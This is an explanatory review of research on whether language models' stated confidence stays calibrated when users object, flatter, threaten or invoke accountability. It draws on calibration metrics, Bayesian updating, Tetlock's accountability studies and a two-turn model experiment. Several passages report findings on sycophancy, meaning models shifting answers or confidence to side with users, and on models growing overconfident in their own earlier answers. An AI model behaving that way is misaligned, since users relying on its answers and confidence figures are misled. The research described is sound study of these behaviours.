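# Whether Language Models' Stated Confidence Stays Calibrated Under Social and Accountability Pressure

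## What stated confidence is and what it means for it to stay calibrated

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution computed from the preceding text. When a user asks a factual question, the model can also state its confidence, a figure for how likely its answer is to be right. Asked for the capital of Australia, for example, it might answer "Canberra, 95%". People use such figures to decide whether to check an answer, and automated systems use them to decide whether to act, look something up or ask a human. The figures are useful for these decisions only if they are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the model is right. Of the answers a calibrated model gives at 95% confidence, about 95 in 100 are right.

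Researchers usually measure calibration by asking a model a question once and scoring the reply. In real conversations, the user may then object, mention a medical degree, pay a compliment, threaten to cancel a subscription, or say that a supervisor will check the answer. Stated confidence that was calibrated before this pressure may not be calibrated afterwards, and developers publish little that would help a user judge. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the technical reports of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures.

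### Three ways to get a confidence from a model

The most direct way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. A typical prompt requests a best guess and the probability, between 0 and 1, that the guess is correct. This reported probability is called verbalized or stated confidence. Models can also state confidence in a phrase, such as "probably" or "I'm fairly sure", which someone must translate into a number before scoring it. Readers do not agree on the translation. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) asked speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest probability that each of 560 hedged answers conveyed. The two bounds were 0.22 to 0.29 apart on average, depending on the language, and Japanese readers took the most confident phrases to mean less than readers of the other six languages did. Models have trouble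 with the translation too. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) gave nine models simulated predictions to describe on a fixed scale from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models mostly chose the same phrase for the same input, but the phrases tracked the underlying probabilities poorly.

Token-probability confidence comes from the distribution out of which the model draws its words. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher reads the probabilities of the letters A to D, rescales them to sum to 1 and takes the largest. For a free answer of *T* tokens to a question *x*, a common choice is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long:

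$$c_{\text{token}} = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\Big)^{1/T}$$

In a variant called P(True), researchers show the model its own answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and measure the probability the model assigns to "true".

The remaining method is to measure agreement among repeated samples. The researcher asks the model the same question ten or twenty times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how often it gives the same answer. If seven out of ten answers are "Canberra", the confidence in that answer is 0.7. This method needs no access to the model's internals, but it multiplies the computation required.

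The methods can give different numbers for the same answer because they measure different things. Token probability depends on wording, so a model may put nearly all its probability on one city but split it between "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra". Agreement measures how consistently a model repeats an answer, and a model can repeat a mistake. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026), a small study of 100 trivia questions, found that every extra sample matched the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of another's eight. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared the methods with GPT-4.1 mini on 50 very hard science questions. Agreement correlated best with correctness, and stated confidence was the best guide to which answers to withhold, but with so few questions the differences could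 easily be due to chance.

The ranking of the methods also depends on the set-up. On multiple-choice questions, Terranova and colleagues found token probabilities the best calibrated across 23 open models, followed by agreement, phrases, and stated numbers. When they removed the answer options and retested some of the models, phrases were better calibrated than token probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) held each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. The average token score was 0.149 when only the bare question came before the answer and 0.732 when the prompt that had produced the answer did. This change reversed which measure was better calibrated in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. It also complicates research on social pressure, because a user's objection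 changes the text before the next answer. A finding that pushback lowers confidence is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure of confidence was used.

Most users have only the stated figure to go on, because most deployed models do not expose their token probabilities. How models produce that figure is less clear. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, at chosen points and observed how its stated confidence changed. They concluded that the model forms a confidence signal just after the end of its answer, before it reaches the request for a rating, and retrieves it later. The internal activity after the answer explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 10% for token probabilities. The stated figure therefore reflects more than token probability,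 though the additional information did not make it better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a later paper by the same lead author, offers a reason. It argues that token probabilities follow the evidence for an answer, while stated confidence reflects how ready the model is to commit to it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) supports this view. It found that six open models gave up to 26% more confidence to an answer framed as their own than to the identical answer from a user. If commitment affects stated confidence, then pressure that changes commitment could change stated confidence even when the evidence stays the same.

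The stated figure can still be informative. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. The decisions carried some information about the true diagnosis that the stated probabilities lacked, but the discrepancy was small in the strongest models.

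### Calibration, discrimination and their scores

A model is calibrated if, at every confidence level *c*,

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c.$$

Calibration is defined over groups of answers, so a calibrated model can still be very uninformative about individual ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence can't be used to identify which answers are more likely to be wrong.

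Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts *N* answers into *M* groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group *B*, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

The Brier score works answer by answer. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

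$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower values are better for both measures. The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. For that reason, it can also be used as a reward in training.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high confidence is overall. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

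Take an invented model that answers 100 questions and uses three confidence levels.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 8.5 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 5.0 |
| All | 100 | 69 | 0.69 | | ECE = 0.07 | 19.8, so Brier = 0.198 |

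Its AUROC is 0.67. A second model that is just as accurate but states 0.69 every time has a better ECE, 0, but a worse Brier score, 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.214, and an AUROC of 0.5. ECE alone would rank the second model higher, even though its confidence can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. Starting from 0.214, the first model's calibration gaps raise its score by 0.007, and its ability to tell some of its good answers from its bad ones lowers it by 0.023.

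ECE has two other weaknesses that matter when testing models under pressure. Its value depends on where the analyst draws the borders between groups, and it ignores whether each gap is positive or negative. A threat that makes a model underconfident and a compliment that makes it overconfident can therefore produce the same ECE. Subtracting accuracy from average confidence shows the direction, but overconfidence on some answers can then cancel underconfidence on others.

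In practice, discrimination is moderate. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed published AUROC values for various confidence measures on factual questions and found that most were between 0.70 and 0.85. In its simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, a model that withholds its least confident answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% also withholds 52% of its correct answers.

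Even one model's calibration can vary widely between tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in mid-2026, stated an average confidence within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy when telling AI-generated portraits from photographs (*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, 2026). In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which tested models as question-answering agents, the same model stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. The gap was much larger for open problems in mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked 100 open conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average estimate was 61.7%, and it settled 10.3% of them. Part of that gap may come from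 the selection, since choosing problems with high estimates favours the ones the model overrates.

Accuracy does not predict calibration either. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored the stated confidence of 15 leading models on 200 questions, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103, and was underconfident on all four types of question. An experiment on pressure therefore needs a baseline from the same model on the same questions, because a model that is 16 points overconfident after a threat may have been just as overconfident before it.

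### Confidence over the turns of a conversation

Once a conversation has several turns, there are several sets of answers to score. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, define ECE@T, the calibration error at turn *T* alone:

$$\text{ECE@}T = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|B_{T,k}|}{|D_T|}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_{T,k}) - \text{conf}(B_{T,k})\big|$$

Here *D<sub>T</sub>* is the set of answers at turn *T*, and *B<sub>T,k</sub>* is the subset in the *k*-th confidence group. Turn 1 is the reply to the opening question, and turn 2 is the reply to the first objection. Pooling the turns can completely hide a calibration failure. If a model always states 80% confidence but is right 95% of the time at turn 1 and 65% at turn 2, the pooled ECE is 0, even though the ECE at each turn is 0.15.

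How much a model's confidence appears to change also depends on which answer a study tracks. Suppose a model chooses A over B with 0.8 confidence, then switches to B with 0.7 confidence after hearing an objection. The model looks nearly steady if the study records only confidence in the current answer, which has fallen by 0.1, but much less so if it records only confidence in the first answer, which has fallen from 0.8 to 0.3.

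In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a given city, gave them advice, and then measured confidence in the option the model had originally chosen, even if it had since switched. They derived confidence from token probabilities, with a correction for calibration. Tracking the original answer suits studies of how far a message moves a model, because confidence is measured in the same answer throughout. A user acting on the latest reply needs the calibration of the current answer. In either case, the confidence and the right-or-wrong label must belong to the same answer. With open-ended questions, the researcher has to ask about the old answer separately, because a confidence of 0.7 in a new answer doesn't show how the other 0.3 is divided among the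 alternatives.

### What "stable" could mean

People who want a model's confidence to be stable under pressure may want the number not to change, to match accuracy with and without pressure, or to change exactly as much as new evidence warrants.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, states 80% confidence each time and is right on 80. A user then disputes every answer without giving reasons, and the model abandons 30 right answers and corrects 5 wrong ones. It still states 80% for each answer, but it is now right on only 80 − 30 + 5 = 55, so it has gone from perfectly calibrated to 25 points overconfident. Its Brier score has worsened from 0.16 to 0.31.

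If the same model had lowered its stated confidence to 55% after the objections, it would be calibrated in both conditions, and a user could rely on the number. Changing a net 25 right answers to wrong ones would still have been a mistake, because a user who disputes everything provides no information about any particular answer. A model can therefore stay calibrated at each turn while giving way to uninformative objections, provided that it lowers its stated confidence to match its reduced accuracy.

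### How far confidence should move

For the third sense of stability there is a standard in probability theory. Take a question with two options. The model puts 0.8 on A. An adviser who is right 70% of the time says B. If A is the right answer, the adviser had a 0.3 chance of saying B; if B is right, a 0.7 chance. Bayes' rule gives the new confidence in A:

$$P(A \mid \text{adviser says } B) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 0.63$$

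Out of 100 such questions, the model answers 80 correctly, and the adviser disputes 24 of those answers. The adviser also disputes 14 of the 20 wrong answers. Since 24 of the 38 disputed answers are right, the model should keep its answer when the adviser disagrees but lower its confidence by 17 points, to about 0.63. When the adviser agrees, the model should raise its confidence to about 0.90, because 56 of those 62 answers are right. A model that states 0.8 in both cases is not using the information in the adviser's response.

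The figure of 0.63 assumes that the model's 0.8 is calibrated to begin with and that the adviser's mistakes are independent of the model's. If the two tend to fail on the same questions, disagreement is weaker evidence against the model. For example, if the adviser is right on 80% of the questions the model gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong (still 70% overall), confidence should fall only to 0.73. Having more answer options lowers the 0.63 instead. With four options, confidence should fall to 0.57 if the model's remaining probability is spread evenly over the other three options and the adviser's errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers.

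The benchmark measures a change of confidence against the information the model had. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) defend this standard in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, arguing that credible evidence sometimes points to the wrong answer and that a model cannot use information it does not have. In an experiment, this standard can conflict with calibration. In the latitude study, Kumaran and colleagues told the model that another language model of a given accuracy had answered. This adviser did not exist, and in the opposing condition its advice contradicted the model's first answer on every question. If the 80% model went through that procedure with an adviser described as 70% accurate, it should lower its confidence to 0.63 on every question and keep every answer. It would still be right 80% of the time, so it would score as 17 points underconfident even though it had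 updated exactly as far as the prompt warranted. The latitude study avoids this problem by comparing the model's confidence with the Bayesian figure. Any experiment in which the advice disputes all answers, or only the right ones, has to deal with it.

Ordinary users do not come with a stated accuracy. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, get round this by asking the model itself for the missing quantities. For an outcome *X* and a piece of evidence *E*, they elicit the probability of *X*, the probability of *E* if *X* is true and the probability of *E* if *X* is false, and compute

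$$P^*(X \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid X)\,P(X)}{P(E \mid X)\,P(X) + P(E \mid \text{not } X)\,(1 - P(X))}$$

The method compares this with the probability the model states after seeing *E*. It then adds an opinion to the prompt, attributed to an unnamed third party in one version and to the user in another. A shift that appears only when the opinion is the user's counts as sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user at the expense of accuracy. The method needs no answer key, so it works on moral and cultural questions. It tests only whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another, so a model with badly mistaken beliefs can pass.

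A model can also fail the Bayesian standard by hardly updating on anything, which makes it look stable. Shapira and colleagues gave models suggested answers that were right half the time and measured how often the models adopted them, though not how confident the models were. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. When the suggestion came from a more credible source, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 would do much better on a test that only measured stability, but it barely distinguished between the two sources and passed up many corrections it should have accepted.

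Under Bayes' rule, a message multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the chance of seeing that message if the answer is right, divided by the chance of seeing it if the answer is wrong. A confidence of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1. If an adviser disagrees with 30% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, their disagreement multiplies those odds by 0.3/0.7. A compliment such as "You're the smartest assistant I've ever used" is equally likely in both cases, so it multiplies the odds by 1, and confidence should stay at 0.8. A threat should also leave confidence unchanged, unless the user makes threats only after spotting a mistake. A threat might also lead the model to redo a calculation and find a slip, in which case the new calculation is evidence and confidence may properly change in response.

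Models do not always meet even this minimal requirement. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had four open models from 2024 play guessing games in which clues arrived one by one. They sometimes replaced a clue with an empty exchange ("Is this a valid hint?" "Yes."). In a game of twenty questions, the stated confidence of Qwen2.5 72B rose from 77.9 to 81.3 on average after the empty exchange. In a city-guessing game, Llama 3.1 8B's P(True) rose from 73.6 to 85.4. Most of the shifts in stated confidence were small, and many could have been due to chance. An experiment on threats or flattery still needs an empty extra turn as a control, because otherwise the measured effect would include any change caused by the conversation getting longer.

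## How accountability changes human judgment

Psychologists use the term accountability for people's expectation that they will have to justify their judgments to someone else. Early studies of its effects seemed to contradict each other. Some accountable people took whatever position would please their audience, some thought more carefully, and others held more firmly to what they had already said. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist now at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed a theory of when each response occurs, and later developed it with Jennifer Lerner.

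Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of Tetlock's original 1985 essay, explains that the theory assumes people want to keep the approval and respect of those they answer to. The theory also assumes that they avoid mental effort where they can. Suppose a junior doctor has to present a diagnosis to her colleagues. If she knows that the head of department suspects pneumonia, and she has not yet committed herself, the easiest course is to say pneumonia too, a shortcut Tetlock calls the acceptability heuristic. If she doesn't know what her colleagues think, she can't take this shortcut, so she engages in pre-emptive self-criticism, testing her diagnosis beforehand against the objections any of them might raise. If she has already written a diagnosis in the patient's notes, changing it would make her look unsure of herself, so she turns to defensive bolstering, putting most of her effort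 into finding reasons why it was right.

There is evidence of conformity and bolstering in simulations of working life. *Do the Right Thing* reports a mock meeting about advertising copy, held with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountable staff did not always favour the most accurate information, and sometimes emphasized what was acceptable to the people they answered to (their "constituencies"). In a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw, decision makers put the most additional money into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board.

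### Testing the three responses together

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tried to produce all three responses in one experiment. They asked 325 people for their views on affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons, and capital punishment. They promised one group anonymity and told everyone else to expect a tape-recorded conversation in which they would have to justify their opinions to another participant. Some learned nothing about this partner, some learned that the partner was consistently liberal, and others that the partner was consistently conservative.

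Half the people in each group wrote down their thoughts on the issues before rating the policies, and the other half afterwards. All the accountable participants knew about the conversation before they gave any ratings, so the order changed only whether people had already committed to a position when they wrote their thoughts.

Two coders scored the written thoughts for "integrative complexity" on a scale from 1 to 7. A participant who wrote only that capital punishment is barbaric scored 1. One who was torn between disgust at the worst crimes and fear of executing an innocent person scored 3. One who explained how the competing views relate scored 5. The policy ratings also ran from 1 to 7, with higher numbers for more liberal positions.

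| Expected partner | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, ratings first | Liberalism, thoughts first | Liberalism, ratings first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (anonymous) | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

The most complex thoughts came from people who wrote before committing themselves and did not know their partner's views, as the theory predicts. The effect was statistically solid but modest, since even this group averaged only 2.05, well below the 3 that coders gave for clearly recognizing two sides. People who knew their partner's politics moved towards them, by 0.69 points for a liberal partner and 0.43 for a conservative one. Among people who had already given their ratings, expecting a conversation made their thoughts simpler. Anonymous participants'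 thoughts did not become simpler after they committed themselves, so commitment led people to bolster their position only when they also expected to defend it.

People shifted their views towards their partner's only when they had written down their own thoughts first. This result went against Tetlock's theory, which described conformity as a nearly automatic shortcut that should work whether or not people have had time to think. Tetlock and colleagues concluded that the participants had tried to see the issues from the partner's side and had partly taken on that view. This makes conformity look more effortful, and perhaps more sincere, than the theory assumed.

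The experiment could not show whether any of this improved judgment. A person can write a complex, balanced paragraph and still be wrong, and the researchers could not score answers for accuracy because questions about tuition or the death penalty have no answer key. They also did not measure confidence.

### What accountability did to confidence

Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, had already used a task with right answers. Participants saw how real test-takers had responded to 16 items of a personality questionnaire, then predicted the same test-takers' responses to 16 more and reported their confidence in those predictions. One group knew its answers would be anonymous. A second learned before seeing any of the test-takers' responses that it would have to justify its predictions. A third learned this after seeing the responses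 but before making predictions.

The group that knew from the start that they would be held accountable formed more complex impressions of the test-takers, made more accurate predictions, and reported more appropriate levels of confidence than either of the other groups. Ruscio (2000), describing this and related experiments in *The Role of Complex Thought in Clinical Prediction*, notes that people who were told only after seeing the evidence made judgments no different from those of people who were not accountable at all. The late group had not publicly committed to anything, but its members had presumably already formed their impressions, and the prospect of justifying them did not make them start again.

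Overconfidence shrinks when accuracy rises, even if confidence stays the same, and this may explain some of the improvement in Tetlock and Kim's experiment. The benefit also seems to come specifically from having to justify oneself. Tetlock and colleagues point out that telling people the task was important had made overconfidence worse in other experiments.

Ruscio's own experiment measured calibration more directly. He gave 112 undergraduates psychological test scores for 100 men and asked them to predict each man's score, from 0 to 19, on an inventory of antisocial behaviour, and to give a range that they were 75% confident contained the true score. In the 106 sets of answers that Ruscio analysed, the median student's ranges contained the true score only 38% of the time, and the best student's did so 62% of the time. The students' ranges averaged 3.4 points wide, whereas a simple statistical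 model's ranges had to be 9.8 points wide to contain the true score 75% of the time.

In Ruscio's study, half the students expected to justify their strategy to their peers in a taped discussion. When all the information they had was useful, their ranges contained the true score more often than the other students' ranges did. This advantage disappeared when Ruscio added three or six test scores that were only weakly related to antisocial behaviour. Accountability did not affect the accuracy of the predictions in any condition. Accountable students were still far too confident, and the result is weaker than Tetlock and Kim's, in which accuracy and confidence both improved.

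### When accountability helps and when it harms

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research to establish when accountability reduces bias, when it does nothing and when it makes matters worse. They concluded that it is most likely to encourage self-critical thought under a demanding set of conditions:

- People learn that they are accountable before they form an opinion.
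- They do not know the audience's views.
- They believe that the audience is well informed and wants accuracy.
- The audience cares about how they reach a judgment more than about any particular result.
- They think the audience has a legitimate reason to ask.

The theory predicts that people will conform to the audience's views if they know them, and will bolster their own position if they have already committed to it. In *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, Beck interviews Tetlock and reads him a passage from the review. It says that people may assert their views more forcefully or stop engaging with the task if they sense that an audience that seems illegitimate wants to influence them. Real institutions rarely meet all the conditions at once. Tetlock told Beck that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice."

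Accountability can harm judgment even when it makes people think harder. In *Accountability*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) asked students to predict the grade point average of Robert, a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some also read irrelevant facts about him, such as that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month. At least 80% of people in a pre-test had rated each of these facts useless for the prediction. The researchers told participants that they might not find the information useful, and that they should predict the average of 3.0 if they had nothing to go on.

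Anonymous students who knew only Robert's study hours predicted a grade 0.58 points away from the average. Adding the irrelevant facts cut this distance to 0.32. Psychologists call this the dilution effect, because useless information weakens the influence of useful information. Among accountable students, the distance fell from 0.62 to 0.11, so the irrelevant facts almost cancelled out the information about study hours. The students' notes show how this happened. One took Robert's failure to date anyone for longer than two months as a sign of emotional instability, and therefore of poor grades. Accountability made the students look for meaning in everything they read without making them better at recognizing what was useful.

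Ruscio expected something similar in his experiment but found no loss of accuracy among accountable students. He had told them which test scores were good predictors and which were poor, and this may have kept their accuracy from falling.

Researchers have found that accountability can do harm in other settings too. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, list experiments in which accountable people put more resources into failing projects, or avoided options merely because the odds were unclear. Hall's (2015) review cites studies linking accountability to more age stereotyping and to flawed performance evaluations. Sometimes accountability makes no measurable difference, as in the 2017 paper *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*.

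### Accountability for the process or for the outcome

People can be accountable for how they reach a judgment or for whether it turns out to be right. A weather forecaster under process accountability has to show that she consulted the right data and reasoned well, while one under outcome accountability is judged only on how accurate her forecasts were.

Laboratory studies have mostly favoured process accountability over outcome accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) cites an experiment by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) in which process accountability produced better-calibrated probability judgments. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates argued that outcome accountability adds pressure without guidance, and compared it to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter. People who answer for their process can also feel safe if they use a defensible method,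 which may keep stress from narrowing their thinking.

The comparison between process and outcome accountability was not entirely fair. Patil and colleagues point out that people in the process conditions usually expected an interview about their reasoning, which may have made them feel that the researchers valued their contribution. In several of the experiments, including that of Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, people in the outcome conditions had no interview and could only earn money for good results. The process conditions were also vague about what counted as good reasoning. People facing a vague standard are much like people facing an audience whose views they don't know, and Tetlock's theory predicts self-criticism in that situation. A workplace with a detailed rulebook might encourage people to follow the rules whether or not the rules work.

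Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, tested both kinds of accountability over ten months. In a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, 1,850 people gave probabilities for events such as a North Korean missile test or a confirmed case of Ebola in the European Union. The tournament had 137 questions, and forecasters could update their answers until each question closed. All of them took the same 90-minute training course, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to be scored on accuracy, on process, or on an equal mix of the two. Half of the process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier tournaments, such as updating often and linking to sources. The other half came from other forecasters' ratings of their written reasons.

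The table gives the Brier score of each group's average forecast. In this study, the score runs from 0 to 2, so for a yes-or-no question it is twice as large as the version defined earlier. The last column shows how often a forecaster's written reasons led a reader to change a forecast.

| Accountable for | Brier score (lower is better) | Readings that led to a changed forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |
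| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |

Outcome accountability produced the most accurate group forecasts. Among individual forecasters, the gap between outcome and process accountability was smaller, at 0.018 points. This gap was absent on questions from early in the season and emerged on later ones, which suggests that people judged on their results gradually learned what worked. Process accountability made people more persuasive, but readers who changed their forecasts gained about the same accuracy whichever group the reasons came from.

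These results do not show which kind of accountability is better for calibration, because Chang and colleagues did not report calibration separately from discrimination. Forecasters in the outcome group received accuracy scores about three times a month, while the process group learned how events had turned out but did not get detailed accuracy scores until the season ended. Some of the outcome group's advantage may have come from this better feedback. The process group also had explicit guidelines, unlike the people in most laboratory studies, which may help explain why the two sets of findings conflict.

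Chang and colleagues also compared accountable forecasters with a group that was not accountable at all. The unaccountable group's average forecast scored 0.411, against 0.282 for a group accountable for outcomes. This difference is large, but the unaccountable forecasters had no training or feedback, and the researchers acknowledge that the two groups were not well matched. Training alone probably does not explain the gap, since another group of outcome-accountable forecasters did equally well without it, scoring 0.269.

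### Whether people think differently or only answer differently

Suppose someone says she is 60% sure when she has to justify her answer, but would have said 80% anonymously. She may have thought of objections and become less sure, or she may be just as sure and have picked a number that is easier to defend. Either change could improve her calibration if she was overconfident. But only new thinking can make her better at telling which of her answers are wrong. A change made for the audience may also not last. Tetlock told Beck about "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards an audience's position and return to their own once the audience has gone.

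In Tetlock and Kim's experiment, one group learned before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their answers, and another learned afterward, but before stating their confidence. If accountability had only made people cautious in their answers, the late warning should have worked as well as the early one. Only the early warning helped, which suggests that it changed how people took in the evidence.

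Tetlock and Boettger used the pattern of students' predictions to test whether accountability only makes people more cautious. Cautious people should stay near the middle of the scale whatever the evidence. Accountable students did so when the evidence was diluted or contradictory, but not when they had several good reasons to expect an extreme result. For example, when told that a student named Robert studied 31 hours a week, found his courses interesting and enjoyed intellectual work, they predicted more extreme grades than anonymous students did. Across the high-grade and low-grade versions of this condition, their predictions were 0.78 points from the average, compared with 0.67 for anonymous students. Results were similar in a second task, about the likelihood that a psychotherapy patient was a child abuser.

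In the same experiment, accountable students were slightly less confident than unaccountable students in both tasks, averaging 4.39 against 4.71 for Robert's grades and 4.42 against 4.71 for the patient. Tetlock and Boettger reported no sign that this drop depended on the kind of evidence. By their own reasoning, cautious answering would produce a general drop like this. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that accountability changed how students made their predictions, but much weaker evidence that it changed how sure they felt.

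Ruscio's results fit a change in thinking somewhat better than a wish to play safe. Students who only wanted to play safe could have given wider ranges in every condition, but accountability improved their ranges only when all the test scores were useful.

Researchers can also compare what people write in private with what they say in public. In the 1989 experiment on political issues, Tetlock and colleagues promised participants that their written thoughts would stay confidential, but told the accountable ones that their conversation partner would see their policy ratings. If people had only been telling the partner what he or she wanted to hear, their private thoughts should not have accounted for the shift in their ratings. Controlling for the number of liberal and conservative thoughts made the shift smaller but did not eliminate it. People seem to have partly changed their minds and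 then adjusted their public answers further. However, someone preparing for a conversation may rehearse arguments on paper without believing them.

A further test is whether accountability makes people better at telling cases apart. Tetlock and Mellers illustrate this with intelligence analysts who have to decide which countries are developing nuclear weapons. Analysts who read the evidence equally well can still make different mistakes, because one raises the alarm at the slightest sign and another waits for near certainty. Pressure from superiors can move an analyst's threshold without improving her ability to tell which countries are developing weapons. Stated confidence can likewise fall by a similar amount in every case without becoming a better guide to which judgments are right. In Ruscio's experiment, the students' ranges were almost useless as a guide to which predictions were wrong.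 For the median student, the correlation between range width and error size was −0.01.

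## How models defend an answer they have already given

People who have committed to a judgment and expect to have to justify it tend to look for reasons why it was right. A language model might do something similar, because it generates each reply from text that includes its earlier ones. Researchers can test this more cleanly with models than with people, because they can delete a model's first answer from the conversation and ask the question again, while a person will usually remember their first answer.

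### The two-turn experiment

Kumaran and colleagues did this in the latitude experiment mentioned earlier. They mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model. In the first turn, the model chose between two latitudes for a city by answering with a single letter, and it was right about 76% of the time. All the confidence figures come from the token probabilities of the two letters, and the model never stated a confidence.

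In the second turn, the model saw the question again, read a message about another language model's answer, and gave a final answer of its own. The researchers varied three parts of this turn:

- They left the model's first answer visible or replaced it with "xx".
- They had the other model agree with the first answer, disagree with it, or give no answer.
- They set the other model's stated accuracy at between 50% (chance level) and 100%, in steps of 10 points.

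These choices combine into 36 versions of the second turn, and Gemma 3 12B answered each of 2,000 questions under all 36. When its first answer was hidden, the model had no record of it, so a "change of mind" only means that the model answered differently the second time.

Across all types of advice, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the other model disagreed, it changed 85.0% of hidden answers and 39.2% of visible ones. It never changed a visible answer without such disagreement.

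Showing the model its first answer also raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21, after the researchers controlled for the advice. The rise was unwarranted because the first answer gave the model no new information about the city. Psychologists call this choice-supportive bias, the tendency to think better of an option because one has chosen it.

The researchers then compared the model's final confidence with that of an ideal observer that updates by Bayes' rule. The table gives the average difference for the three models whose token probabilities they could analyse. A positive difference means the model was too confident in its first answer, and a negative difference means it was not confident enough.

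| Other model | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no answer | Hidden | 0.001 | −0.079 | −0.154 |
| Gives no answer | Visible | 0.210 | 0.144 | 0.136 |
| Agrees | Hidden | 0.051 | 0.027 | −0.015 |
| Agrees | Visible | 0.090 | 0.069 | 0.047 |
| Disagrees | Hidden | −0.300 | −0.338 | −0.312 |
| Disagrees | Visible | 0.086 | 0.007 | −0.250 |

Gemma 3 12B matched the ideal observer almost exactly when it received no advice and its first answer was hidden, so the second turn alone did not distort its confidence. GPT-4o's confidence in its first choice fell by about 0.15 in the same condition, so being asked again may explain part of its low score after disagreement.

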